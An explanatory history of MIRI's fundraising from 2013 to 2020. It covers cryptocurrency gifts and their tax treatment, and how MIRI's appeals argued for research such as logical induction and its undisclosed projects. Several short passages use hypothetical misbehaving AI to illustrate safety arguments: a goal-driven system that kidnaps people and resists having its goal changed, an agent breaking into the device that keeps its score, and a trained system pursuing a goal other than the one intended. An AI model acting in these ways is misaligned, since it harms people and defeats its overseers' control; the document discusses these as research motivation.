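In December 2019, MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. A year later, the plan had stopped for reasons other than a lack of money, and some researchers were leaving after the project they had worked on failed.

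## Cryptocurrency gifts and the surge of 2017

Several of the surprise gifts that MIRI left out of its forecasts came from people who had made money in cryptocurrency. In the 2017 drive, two thirds of the money arrived in bitcoin, ether or another digital currency. A year later, after prices had fallen, the share was about 6 percent.

### Jed McCaleb's XRP

MIRI already accepted bitcoin donations in late 2013, when Muehlhauser decided to accept XRP as well. He asked Jed McCaleb, the creator of Ripple, for advice, and McCaleb replied that he had been thinking of giving MIRI some XRP, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. Muehlhauser had not known that McCaleb liked MIRI's research. The gift was worth about $525,000 at that day's exchange rate and was the largest single donation MIRI had ever received.

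McCaleb's gift was hard to value. An exchange rate reflects recent trades, which are often small. He gave tens of millions of XRP, priced at about two cents each, and anyone selling that many at once would have had to accept lower and lower offers. The price also moved quickly, and it rose sharply soon after MIRI received the coins.

MIRI (2014) told supporters that it had more XRP than it made sense to hold. It sold some for dollars, exchanged some for bitcoin, and kept what Muehlhauser called "a significant chunk" as an investment. It also offered to sell XRP directly to its supporters, which would reduce its holding and bring new users to Ripple. The offer included another blog's favourable description of XRP. MIRI was therefore promoting a currency that it wanted to sell and that its largest donor had created, though it was open about both.

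By 27 March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for roughly $227,000, about 73 percent more than the coins' recorded value of about $131,000 on the day of the gift. It needed another $298,000 from the remaining coins to reach $525,000, which it could get even if the price fell to about three quarters of its level when the coins were given. Muehlhauser thought it "quite plausible" that MIRI would receive at least $525,000 in total.

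MIRI may have received less. Its 2014 tax return, as summarised by Civic Intelligence, lists $512,105 in "other securities" at the start of the year, only $13,996 at the end, and an investment loss of $117,755. The summary does not describe these securities, but the first figure is close to the value of McCaleb's gift. If they were mostly XRP, the currency made up more than a quarter of MIRI's assets at the start of 2014, and MIRI sold nearly all of it that year, probably at falling prices.

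XRP later rose about 300-fold during 2017, according to CoinDesk's *State of Blockchain* (2018), so MIRI would have done far better to wait. But it could not have known that, and it had salaries to pay. Missouri Southern State University published a note advising charities to sell donated bitcoin on the next business day. By that standard, MIRI took a considerable risk by keeping any XRP as an investment.

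### Why people give coins instead of cash

In March 2014 the IRS (2014), the American tax agency, announced that it would treat cryptocurrency as property, so people who sell it at a profit owe tax on the gain. A donor who gives it to a public charity instead owes no tax on the gain and can usually deduct its full market value from taxable income. The main conditions, according to DonorsTrust's *Donating Bitcoin and Other Convertible Virtual Currency*, are that the donor must have held the coins as an investment for more than 12 months and that the deduction can't exceed 30 percent of the donor's adjusted gross income in the year of the gift.

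McCaleb gave his XRP a few months before this announcement. The same rules presumably covered his gift, because the IRS was explaining how existing principles applied to cryptocurrency and warned that people who had treated it differently in the past could face penalties.

Suppose a donor bought coins for $1,000 several years ago and they are now worth $100,000. The donor pays 20 percent tax on capital gains and 35 percent on other income, and earns enough to use the whole deduction.

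| | Sell the coins and give the proceeds | Give the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax | $19,800 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $80,200 | $100,000 |
| Income tax saved | $28,070 | $35,000 |
| Cost to donor, compared with selling and keeping the money | $52,130 | $45,200 |

The charity gets almost $20,000 more when the donor gives the coins, and the donor pays about $7,000 less. Each dollar that reaches the charity costs the donor 45 cents instead of 65.

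The 12-month condition favoured people who had bought early. Ether cost less than $10 at the start of 2017 and more than $719 at the end, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Building a Secure Future, One Blockchain at a Time*, part of a report to the US Congress. Someone who bought ether in March 2017 and donated it that December could deduct only the purchase price.

Donors who gave bitcoin worth more than $5,000 also needed a qualified appraisal. The charity confirmed only that it had received the coins, not what they were worth, as Taxgirl's *IRS Clarifies Tax Treatment for Virtual Currency Charitable Donations* (2020) explains. If the charity sold them within three years, it had to report the sale to the IRS, which could then compare the price with the donor's deduction.

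Taxes can't explain every gift. Vitalik Buterin, who made the largest one in December 2017, is Canadian and probably had no American tax to save. People whose coins have risen a hundredfold may also give because they have much more money than they expected, or because they don't want nearly all of it in one volatile currency.

### Why MIRI's supporters had coins to give

Most of MIRI's larger donors in 2013 had found it through Yudkowsky's writing, much of which appeared on LessWrong. People on LessWrong had taken an interest in bitcoin very early. *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy*, by Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with the site's readers, describes the connection. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, contacted Wei Dai before almost anyone else, and Hal Finney was the first person besides Nakamoto to make a bitcoin transaction. Dai and Finney both wrote on LessWrong. When the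 first post about bitcoin appeared there in early 2011, one bitcoin cost 91 cents. Gwern, another member, predicted that it could be worth more than $10,000.

Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, how much they had made from cryptocurrency by December 2017. Nine percent of respondents had made at least $1,000. Among those who had come from LessWrong, 15 percent had made more than $1,000 and 3 percent more than $100,000. If that 3 percent also applied to the 571 people who gave to MIRI in 2016, about 17 of them would have made more than $100,000. The survey was informal, and MIRI's donors may have differed from the blog's readers, but gifts from a handful of such people could greatly increase the total of a drive that usually raised well under $1 million.

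Alexander gave the community only a C, because many members had agreed that bitcoin was a good bet but never bought any. He also noted that members were unusually fond of arguments about small chances of enormous payoffs. They had used such arguments both for buying bitcoin and for caring about superintelligent AI, which may be one reason the same people bought coins and supported MIRI. In a later speech, *The Inevitable Speech About Crypto*, Alexander thanked Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and McCaleb for supporting organisations such as MIRI.

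### The gifts of 2017

On 30 May 2017 an anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether. The gift was a surprise, according to MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017), and almost twice the value of McCaleb's. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) called it the largest donation MIRI had received. It could cover nearly half of MIRI's spending that year.

By the time the December drive opened, MIRI had raised about $3.16 million in 2017, slightly more than its $3 million goal for the year. Most of that came from the ether and Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million, and other donors had given about $900,000.

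The combined value of the cryptocurrencies tracked by CoinDesk tripled in the last three months of 2017 and passed $600 billion. Bitcoin, which had started the year just under $1,000, rose above $19,000 before falling back.

Around mid-December, MIRI announced that it had received $697,638 from 137 donors, 76 percent of it in cryptocurrency. More than half of the total was a single bitcoin gift from Christian Calderon, whom MIRI described as a cryptocurrency enthusiast. Cryptocurrency made up 48 percent of the rest. Marius van Voorden, an early bitcoin investor, gave $59,251, and other supporters gave about $100,000 in cryptocurrency.

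Buterin gave ether worth $763,970 near the end of the drive. The poker players also paid their match in cryptocurrency.

| Cryptocurrency in the December 2017 drive | Amount | Share of the drive's total |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | 31% |
| Christian Calderon | $367,575 | 15% |
| Poker players' match | $300,000 | 12% |
| Marius van Voorden | $59,251 | 2% |
| Other gifts (estimate) | About $162,000 | 6% |
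| Total | About $1.65 million | 66% |

The match and the gifts from Buterin, Calderon and van Voorden therefore supplied about 60 percent of the $2.5 million. Including the ether from May, MIRI received at least $2.66 million in cryptocurrency in 2017, about 45 percent of the revenue on its tax return.

MIRI seems to have sold these coins faster than it sold McCaleb's XRP. At the end of 2017 it had $314,985 in "other securities" and about $3.7 million in cash, according to Civic Intelligence. Unless MIRI counted coins as cash, it had already sold at least four fifths of the cryptocurrency it received in December.

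### Large and small donors

MIRI published enough detail about the 2017 drive to show how much came from gifts of different sizes.

| Size of gift | Number | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000, as named by MIRI | 4 donors and the poker match | $1,590,796 | 64% |
| $5,000 to $50,000 | 42 donors | $631,595 | 25% |
| $500 to $5,000 | 75 donors | $113,556 | 5% |
| Everything else | About 235 donors | $168,678 | 7% |

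The top row includes $100,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on dangers to human survival. The bottom row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows. About 235 people giving less than $500 each could have contributed at most about $118,000, so at least $50,000 of the remainder must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from employers or a large donor whom MIRI did not name.

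Roughly two thirds of the donors therefore gave less than 5 percent of the money together. Without them, the drive would still have passed its highest target by more than $1 million. The 42 donors who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 mattered much more, averaging about $15,000 each. MIRI (2015) had given donors in the same range much of the credit for reaching the first two targets of the summer 2015 drive.

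### The 2017 drive without cryptocurrency

Without cryptocurrency, the 2017 drive would have raised about $852,000, almost exactly MIRI's second target of $850,000. That is 43 percent more than the 2016 drive raised, but less than the roughly $960,000 raised by the two 2015 drives together, so 2017 would not have been a record year.

Most of the $852,000 arrived late. By mid-December, MIRI had received only about $167,000 in non-cryptocurrency donations. Some of the money came through appeals by supporters. The blogger Jacob Falkovich wrote a fundraising post and offered his own match, which MIRI thought had plausibly brought in more than $27,000 in a week.

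This calculation only roughly estimates what MIRI would have raised if coin prices had stayed low. Some people who gave coins would have given dollars instead, so $852,000 may be too low. But it may also be too high, because it includes any dollar gifts that depended on the boom. Some donors may have sold coins at a profit and given part of the proceeds, and a few may have given more because their remaining coins had risen in value.

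Excluding cryptocurrency, the 2018 fundraiser raised about $895,000, slightly more than in 2017, but about $330,000 of that was matching money from poker players, employers and Facebook. Donors themselves gave the other $565,000 or so, down from between $750,000 and $850,000 in 2017, depending on how much of that year's total came from employers. Their non-cryptocurrency giving therefore fell by roughly a quarter to a third.

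### When prices fell

Cryptocurrency made up about 6 percent of the 2018 fundraiser, or roughly $57,000, down from $1.65 million. Ó Riain attributed the fall to lower prices. More than half of the 2018 amount probably came through the WeTrust campaign, which brought MIRI about $31,000 in ether.

Ether was worth about $100 during that drive, judging by Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Just Gave $300K in Crypto to Three Ethereum Startups* (2018). That was about 86 percent less than at the end of 2017. If donors had given as many coins as the year before, all of them ether, MIRI would have received about $230,000, four times what it got.

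The absence of large donors explains most of the difference. Without Buterin, Calderon and the poker players, the cryptocurrency gifts of 2017 came to about $220,000, which would have been worth about $31,000 at ether's 2018 price. Holders gave roughly $36,000 in 2018, not counting WeTrust's match, so smaller donors may have given about as many coins as before. The comparison is rough because some of them gave bitcoin, whose price changed differently from ether's.

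The drive's figures also exclude some of the money from cryptocurrency fortunes. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor among its largest donors for 2018, probably the person who gave $1.02 million outside the drive that year. This donor probably sent dollars, because charities report donated coins as noncash gifts, and MIRI's tax return shows only $208,943 in such gifts for 2018.

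After the 2019 drive, Ó Riain wrote that some donors had "explicitly told" MIRI they were waiting for a better ether price before giving again. They had some reason to wait if they expected the price to recover, since the same coins would then fund more research and bring a larger deduction. Donors who had bought near the peak had also lost the tax advantage of giving coins, and would do better to sell them, claim the loss and give cash.

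Low cryptocurrency prices can explain most of the $1.9 million fall between the 2017 and 2019 drives, since the cryptocurrency MIRI received in 2017 amounts to as much as 87 percent of that difference. They can explain at most about a sixth of the $351,000 fall from 2018 to 2019, because MIRI received only $57,000 in cryptocurrency in 2018.

### Do higher prices mean larger drives?

| Drive | Total | Cryptocurrency prices |
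|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | $595,947 | At the start of 2017, bitcoin just under $1,000 and ether under $10 |
| December 2017 | $2,504,625 | Bitcoin peaked above $19,000; ether ended the year above $719 |
| 2018 | $951,817 | Ether about $100 in mid-December |
| 2019 | $601,120 | Ether about $175 in May and far below its 2017 price during the drive |

The May 2019 ether price comes from Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Buterin, Joe Lubin Back $700K Donation to Ethereum Project MolochDAO* (2019), which reported a gift of 4,000 ether. The fundraisers before 2016 add little, because ether did not trade until 2015 and matching funds limited most of the earlier totals.

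Prices and totals were both highest in 2017, but the table shows little more than that. Ether was worth at least ten times as much during the 2018 drive as at the start of 2017, yet MIRI received very little cryptocurrency in 2018. With only four drives, anything else unusual about December 2017 would fit the totals as well as coin prices do. MIRI had a large match that month, and Congress passed a tax law that would make charitable deductions useless to many people from 2018, which gave them a reason to donate early. One decision by Buterin accounts for almost a third of the year's total.

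The individual gifts are better evidence. Two thirds of the 2017 total arrived in cryptocurrency, and few of those donors could have given as much if prices had not risen. McCaleb also gave his XRP during a sharp rise in prices. But even these gifts show only that a boom makes very large donations possible. MIRI can't predict from them how much it will receive in the next boom, since that depends on whether a few particular people decide to give.

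In 2021, when ether had reached about $4,170, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* announced a cryptocurrency gift that MIRI had sold for $15.6 million. It said the gift came from the anonymous donor who had given the $1.01 million in 2017. MIRI's transparency page instead attributes the 2017 gift to a different Ethereum investor and lists the 2021 donor as having also given in 2018. In its 2026 review of the December 2025 drive, MIRI suggested that weak cryptocurrency markets may have reduced giving from donors who had supported it in boom years.

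## How the appeals argued for the research

Most of MIRI's donors could not check the mathematics they were funding. MIRI's early appeals mainly listed what it had produced. From 2015 it argued at length for its view of AI, and from 2018 it asked donors to support research that it would not show them.

### Lists of papers and plans

MIRI's 2013 and 2014 appeals, like its 2012 one, listed what it had done and what it planned to do. In the summer of 2014, MIRI told donors that since opening its previous drive it had hired two researchers, Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and produced five papers and book chapters, eleven technical reports, a short book called *Smarter Than Us* and 49 interviews with experts. It had also held a workshop and begun supporting eight independent discussion groups. The appeal did not explain how any of this would make AI safer, but it linked newcomers to an essay called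 "Why MIRI?".

Donors could later check whether MIRI had carried out several of its plans. MIRI promised an overview of the problems it wanted to solve. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015) reports that the overview was published in a set of seven papers, in time for a conference in January 2015. MIRI also promised to finish editing a book of Yudkowsky's posts, which came out as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

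But the lists only showed how much work MIRI had done. Seven of the eleven technical reports came from a single workshop, and counting the reports didn't tell a donor whether any of them contained an important result. In October 2013, even Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who followed MIRI closely, told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that he didn't "really know what you guys are doing or why", according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

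### The explanatory posts of 2015

From 1 July to 28 August 2015, MIRI published thirteen posts to go with its appeal. It hoped they would help donors "make more informed decisions".

In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Soares described a conference in Puerto Rico that January. He had expected to argue about whether superintelligent machines were dangerous, but the AI researchers there quickly agreed that the problem needed work. An open letter followed, along with a list of research priorities that cited MIRI's papers extensively. This was good evidence that experts took the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that MIRI's mathematics would reduce it.

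Soares set out the case for worrying about AI in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), with replies to people who disagreed.

| Claim | Opposing view | Soares's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have a general ability to solve problems | The mind is a collection of special-purpose modules, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued | People master subjects that their ancestors never met |
| AI could become much more intelligent than humans | Intelligence is too complex to program for centuries, or humans are already near the physical limit | The human genus is only 2.8 million years old, so what sets it apart can't be very complicated; a simulated brain could run thousands of times faster than a real one |
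| Highly intelligent AI would shape the future | An AI would face too much competition and would have to work within the human economy | Groups with better technology have often dominated their rivals, and an AI could gain such a lead |
| Such AI would not be beneficial by default | A smarter AI would understand human values better and act on them | A system can understand what people want without pursuing it |

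Nobody had a smarter-than-human machine to study, so these replies rely on analogies and thought experiments. To support the last claim, Soares imagined a system programmed to bring about a future without cancer. The system's shortest route to that future might involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting anyone who tried to change its goal. He considered the third claim the most uncertain, because it depends on whether an AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

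The argument from evolution doesn't show that engineers will soon understand what separates humans from other apes. The difference may be fairly simple, but evolution produced it without understanding anything. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that people could likewise reach human-level AI by trial and error. That makes the danger more plausible, and it also means that AI might arrive before anyone has the theory MIRI was looking for.

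A reader could accept all four claims and still see no reason to give to MIRI. In *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI (2015) said it looked for problems that researchers would be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". It then kept those that mathematicians could start on immediately, that other AI researchers were unlikely to solve anyway, and that people would have to solve before they could safely hand them to a machine.

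Its main example was a computer the size of Jupiter with a single goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows what program to run on it. Researchers do know, given unlimited computing power, how to write a program that earns the highest possible score on a task:

1. List every program, up to some length, that could be generating what the machine observes.
2. Discard the ones that don't fit the observations so far, and give more weight to the simpler ones that remain.
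3. Use these to predict the score each possible plan would earn, and carry out the best plan.

The machine only has to read a number from each program's output. To make diamond, it would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world. It would also have to recognise them again after changing the model, for example when it discovered quantum mechanics. Giving it a score for each diamond would not solve the problem, because it could earn the highest score by breaking into the device that keeps the score.

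MIRI argued that solving a problem in principle usually helps people solve it in practice. It gave the example of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had enough computing power to examine every possible game. Forty-six years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion using the same basic ideas, though it could not examine every game. MIRI also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before modern computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability theory on firm foundations.

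These precedents show that such work can succeed, but not how often, because MIRI mentioned only successes. They also show how slow it can be. With a gap as long as the one between Shannon and Deep Blue, a 2015 breakthrough would not have produced practical results until the early 2060s.

MIRI had one actual experiment to cite. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit to produce a regular signal. The circuit it found used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit would have been useless anywhere else, and testing it in a simulation without radio waves would not have revealed the problem. The experiment supports MIRI's claim that testing alone can't make a powerful system safe, though it doesn't show that MIRI's kind of theory would make one safe.

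### Reasons to give now and reasons to wait

In *Why Now Matters*, Soares wrote that he would very likely choose $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. He thought that large funders might enter the field in the meantime, and that MIRI would then need other donors less. AI researchers were also just beginning to decide how to study safety, and he thought MIRI could influence them more by growing in 2015 than by waiting until 2018.

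A donation that loses half its value in five years loses about 13 percent a year, so a donor who waited would need to earn about 15 percent a year on the money to do as much good. Soares was right about the funders, since Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI the next year and provided most of MIRI's income by 2020. It is much harder to say whether growing early gave MIRI the influence he hoped for.

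Some readers wanted to wait because they could not judge the research. One who had just given $100 commented, "I lack the IQ and training to judge the quality of MIRI's work". This donor was inclined to give more once mainstream AI researchers were involved, but expected the money to do less good by then. Maxwell Fritz, a financial trader, told MIRI he accepted that AI was a real concern but had no idea whether MIRI had the right people or approach. He wanted to hear from impressive experts with no connection to MIRI.

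MIRI pointed out in response that it had published seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014, and that both the leading AI textbook and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* cited Yudkowsky's ideas. Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn broadly supported its work. But all four were MIRI advisers, and Tallinn was one of its largest donors, so they were not the independent experts Fritz had asked for. MIRI acknowledged that it had published many results itself, partly because reviewers had found some papers interesting but their motivation too strange.

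MIRI advised its most sceptical readers, those who needed a detailed independent assessment, "to wait a bit for the wider academic community to respond", which it thought would take a year or two. But it also warned that waiting had serious downsides.

Both could be good advice. By Soares's figures, a gift made two years later would do about three quarters as much good. Suppose a donor thought MIRI's research was equally likely to be sound or worthless, expected to know which in two years, and would give to another charity if it was worthless. On average, giving $1,000 immediately would do as much good as spending $500 on sound research. Waiting would do as much good as spending about $380 on sound research now, plus half the good $1,000 could do at the other charity. Waiting is therefore better if that charity does at least a quarter as much good per dollar as sound MIRI research.

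In 2016, Open Philanthropy arranged an assessment with twelve anonymous reviewers. Soares (2016) replied to them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

MIRI had also told donors how to measure its success. It planned to produce a few good papers for leading venues, and its researchers and associates co-authored two at a top AI conference in 2016. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) gave a longer list of measures that included papers, conferences attended, workshop participants and the size of the research team. He also listed progress on the core technical problems, which he called "a very fuzzy metric". Donors most needed to know about this progress, and Soares tracked the other numbers partly because it was so hard to measure.

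### Logical induction and the goal for 2020

In September 2016, four days before the drive opened, MIRI released a substantial result. "Logical Induction", a paper by Scott Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues, describes how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory is little help with this because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even before anyone has found a proof.

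In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Soares explained logical induction by comparing it to a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The reasoner trades at these prices with anyone who wants to buy or sell. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from it.

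Suppose a fast program can print an endless list of true statements, and the reasoner keeps pricing them at 60 cents. A trader could buy one share of each statement and make 40 cents on each. To prevent this, the reasoner must raise its prices toward $1, often long before it can prove the statements. If no fast method can predict a distant digit of pi, the share for "this digit is a 7" should cost about 10 cents, because any other price would let traders profit over many such digits.

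"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist and gives an algorithm for one, though it is far too slow to use. Soares hoped the idea would help in building AI that learns what people want by watching them. For example, if someone makes a losing move in chess, the AI should not conclude that they wanted to lose. It needs to model a person who has not worked out all the consequences of a move.

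Specialists received the result well. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gave a short account of it in a volume of proceedings, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. In *Logical Induction*, a post on an investor's blog, Peter (2016) considered it potentially important but somewhat hard for non-mathematicians to read.

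The theorem was probably the best evidence MIRI ever gave donors that its researchers could solve the problems they set themselves, but it did not show that those problems mattered for safety. In its 2016 appeal, MIRI argued that only a small share of possible designs for advanced AI could be made safe, and that developers were unlikely to find one unless they understood how their systems reasoned. It therefore wanted to inspire techniques with better theory behind them than the machine learning of the time. Soares acknowledged in the appeal that MIRI had not yet written up most of its reasons for choosing its research this way, so donors had to take much of the link between the theorem and safe AI on trust.

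The same appeal named a goal that experts could check, a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. AIXI is an equation by computer scientist Marcus Hutter that defines an ideal intelligence. It works like the three-step method for earning a high score, but it includes programs of any length. It also treats the machine as separate from the world and interacting with it only through actions and observations.

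*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on LessWrong's old wiki, gives the example of an AIXI that lifts an anvil above its own head. It can learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its memory, but it remains confident that damage to its body will never corrupt that memory. One character suggests lowering its reward whenever it lifts an anvil or plays near a volcano. That might work for anvils and volcanoes, but programmers would have to think of every other danger too.

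A naturalized version would be part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. Soares wanted a theory that a programmer with unlimited computing power could use to build a system that reliably pursued a goal such as making diamond. The theory would have to explain how such a system should reason about mathematics it hasn't worked out and predict what would happen if it acted differently. When he first described the goal in June 2015, he called five years "a pretty wildly optimistic timeline".

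MIRI did not reach this goal. Logical induction covered one part of the problem, but in late 2018 MIRI told donors that it still did not know how to characterise good reasoning and decisions for an agent embedded in its environment. In its December 2020 update, MIRI presented two new mathematical frameworks and did not mention the goal. Cartesian frames do not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism covers reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true one. After 2016, MIRI's appeals did not set a date for any research result.

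### Reasoning backwards from a good future

In December 2017 MIRI tried to connect its work to the long-term future. It worked backward from a good outcome, asking at each step what would most likely lead there, until it reached something it could work on. Its argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across as many subjects as people can.

| Step | What MIRI thought a good outcome would need |
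|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about |
| 2 | A stable period gives people time to reach sound conclusions |
| 3 | Before that, the period of acute danger comes to an end |
| 4 | Someone has a technology that can end it |
| 5 | AGI systems limited to particular tasks help develop this technology |
| 6 | Developers build an aligned AGI with only the abilities it needs for this |
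| 7 | A careful project has a lead over its rivals and understands in detail how its system works |
| 8 | Researchers steer early toward designs that people can understand and align |

MIRI intended its own research to help with step 8. It would study gaps in current theories of reasoning and share what it learned with leading AI developers.

Step 7 looks like the weakest. The project would need good security, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, and enough of a lead to spend a long time on safety. MIRI did not believe any such project existed, and its mathematical research would not create one. Steps 4 and 5 are also doubtful, because MIRI did not name the technology that would end the danger, and it expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end it. Step 8 was a problem for MIRI's own work, since good theory would help only if developers adopted it in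 time.

Reasoning backwards can also make a plan look more promising than it is. Because it starts by assuming success, it can identify the most likely route to a good future without showing that this route is likely. If each of the eight steps had an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the steps it depended on had succeeded, the chance of all eight succeeding would be about 17 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be about 0.4 percent. MIRI gave no probabilities, though it acknowledged other routes and thought some of them were worth funding.

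This was the clearest account MIRI had given donors of how its mathematics might affect the world, and they could see exactly where they disagreed with it. But they could not test most of it within a few years.

### Deconfusion and secrecy

Just before the 2018 drive, Soares described, without technical details, the research MIRI had begun the year before. Modern neural networks learn through gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that improve their results. MIRI wanted to build AI systems on a different foundation that would make them easier to understand and align. It also wanted to find ways to make parts of a system's thinking transparent, and to run software experiments on certain alignment problems.

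Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but students today can reason about it correctly because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts. Similarly, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the ideas in a few equations. He thought alignment research was still at Faraday's stage. Logical induction excited him because MIRI had become a little less confused about how to reason under mathematical uncertainty.

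This kind of progress is hard for donors to see. Soares admitted that, for now, anyone judging it would have to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations.

MIRI then adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", which made its research harder to judge. It would keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them, usually an expected benefit for safety.

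MIRI preferred to delay publishing its discoveries partly because a discovery about how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. Soares's example of a discovery without this risk was interval arithmetic, which lets a computer track how large an error could be but doesn't make calculations any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, he argued, it should publish them as widely as possible. His example of a discovery with the risk was probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI could not predict which kind of discovery it would make, so it preferred to wait, possibly for a very long time.

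Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. Some researchers, including Soares, had avoided pursuing ideas because they had not considered whether these could be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares also expected researchers to spend less time explaining half-finished ideas that he thought few outsiders could use. One reader of *On MIRI’s new research directions* called the policy "quite sensible" because it would help researchers focus.

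The same ideas could be both useless to outsiders and potentially dangerous, because an idea can be useless now and lead to something dangerous years later. The claim about speed had less support because it rested on what researchers said about their own thinking. People who feel more productive in private may also lack critics who would notice their mistakes.

Soares said the policy's costs included the loss of outside feedback and greater difficulty in hiring and collaborating. He also warned that donors would find it harder "to know whether our work is worth supporting". MIRI accepted this partly because it needed money less urgently than before. The policy also complicated MIRI's 2017 plan to share its insights with AI developers. MIRI could still share them privately, but it had not decided what to share or with whom.

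MIRI gave donors a general description of the new research rather than papers on it. It also pointed to its earlier record, which Soares presented as a history of successful deconfusion. People close to MIRI vouched for the work too. Anna Salamon, a board member and the president of CFAR, wrote that without the idea of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane", but that with it they seemed to be aimed straight at the critical problem.

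MIRI continued to publish some of its work on agent foundations, its mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner embedded in the world should think and decide. It described its recent public results as "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers. "Risks from Learned Optimization" came out in 2019. The other paper was Soares's solution to the original "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how an AI can trust a successor it designs. That paper was not among the publications MIRI highlighted in its 2019 appeal or 2020 update.

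### The public work of 2019 and the failed project

"Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, was the main publication in the 2019 appeal. It concerns the possibility that a system trained for one goal ends up pursuing another. Soares had illustrated the same danger with evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced people who use birth control. MIRI was pleased with how much discussion and research the paper had already prompted, and donors could check this for themselves. Hubinger joined MIRI that year. MIRI also reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein, first presented in 2017.

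As MIRI pointed out, none of this was a good guide to its undisclosed research. Donors had only a series of brief reports on that work.

| Date | What MIRI told supporters about the new research |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | It was beginning to explore new directions, and most of what it tried would not work |
| November 2018 | Nobody involved expected the research "to die soon", and some hoped it might eventually help with every basic alignment problem |
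| December 2019 | Progress was slower than expected but steady, and more exciting results should come "before too long" |
| December 2020 | The project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed" |

In 2019 Soares based his claim of steady progress on feeling less confused each week. For example, he described realising that order theory, a branch of mathematics about how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He also said he was disappointed to have spent so much time on such groundwork instead of getting important results. Even so, MIRI told donors that more researchers would speed up the work. A careful reader might have lowered their expectations that December, but could not have known that MIRI's leaders would give up on the project within a year.

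Soares used "largely failed" to mean that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. They had lost hope partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some colleagues were still trying to rescue it. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong (MIRI 2020).

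The reason the project failed would matter to anyone deciding whether to fund MIRI again. Poor execution would be a reason to doubt the team, and a flawed theory a reason to doubt its leaders' judgment about which ideas were promising. If the problem was too hard, the project may still have been a reasonable bet. Outsiders could not help work out which explanation was right, because MIRI had not published the research.

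The project was part of MIRI's largest line of research in these years. MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020, but did not say how much of that went to the new directions. If MIRI had published the work, donors would have had a chance to notice problems early, instead of relying on the people who ran the project to report them. The project might still have failed, since public research on hard problems often does.

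## Outside reviews, large grants and the missed goals of 2016 and 2019

Donors who could not judge MIRI's research themselves could follow the lead of someone who had tried. Some looked to Open Philanthropy, which had asked specialists to read MIRI's papers, and others to individuals who publicly explained where they were giving and why. When MIRI was short of money in December 2016, it pointed donors to recent evaluations by Daniel Dewey, Nick Beckstead, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ben Hoskin. Dewey and Beckstead had investigated MIRI for Open Philanthropy, which published an unflattering review that year.

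### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

Open Philanthropy found MIRI especially hard to evaluate because its work often fell outside any established academic field. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, the subject of logical induction. The fifth, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

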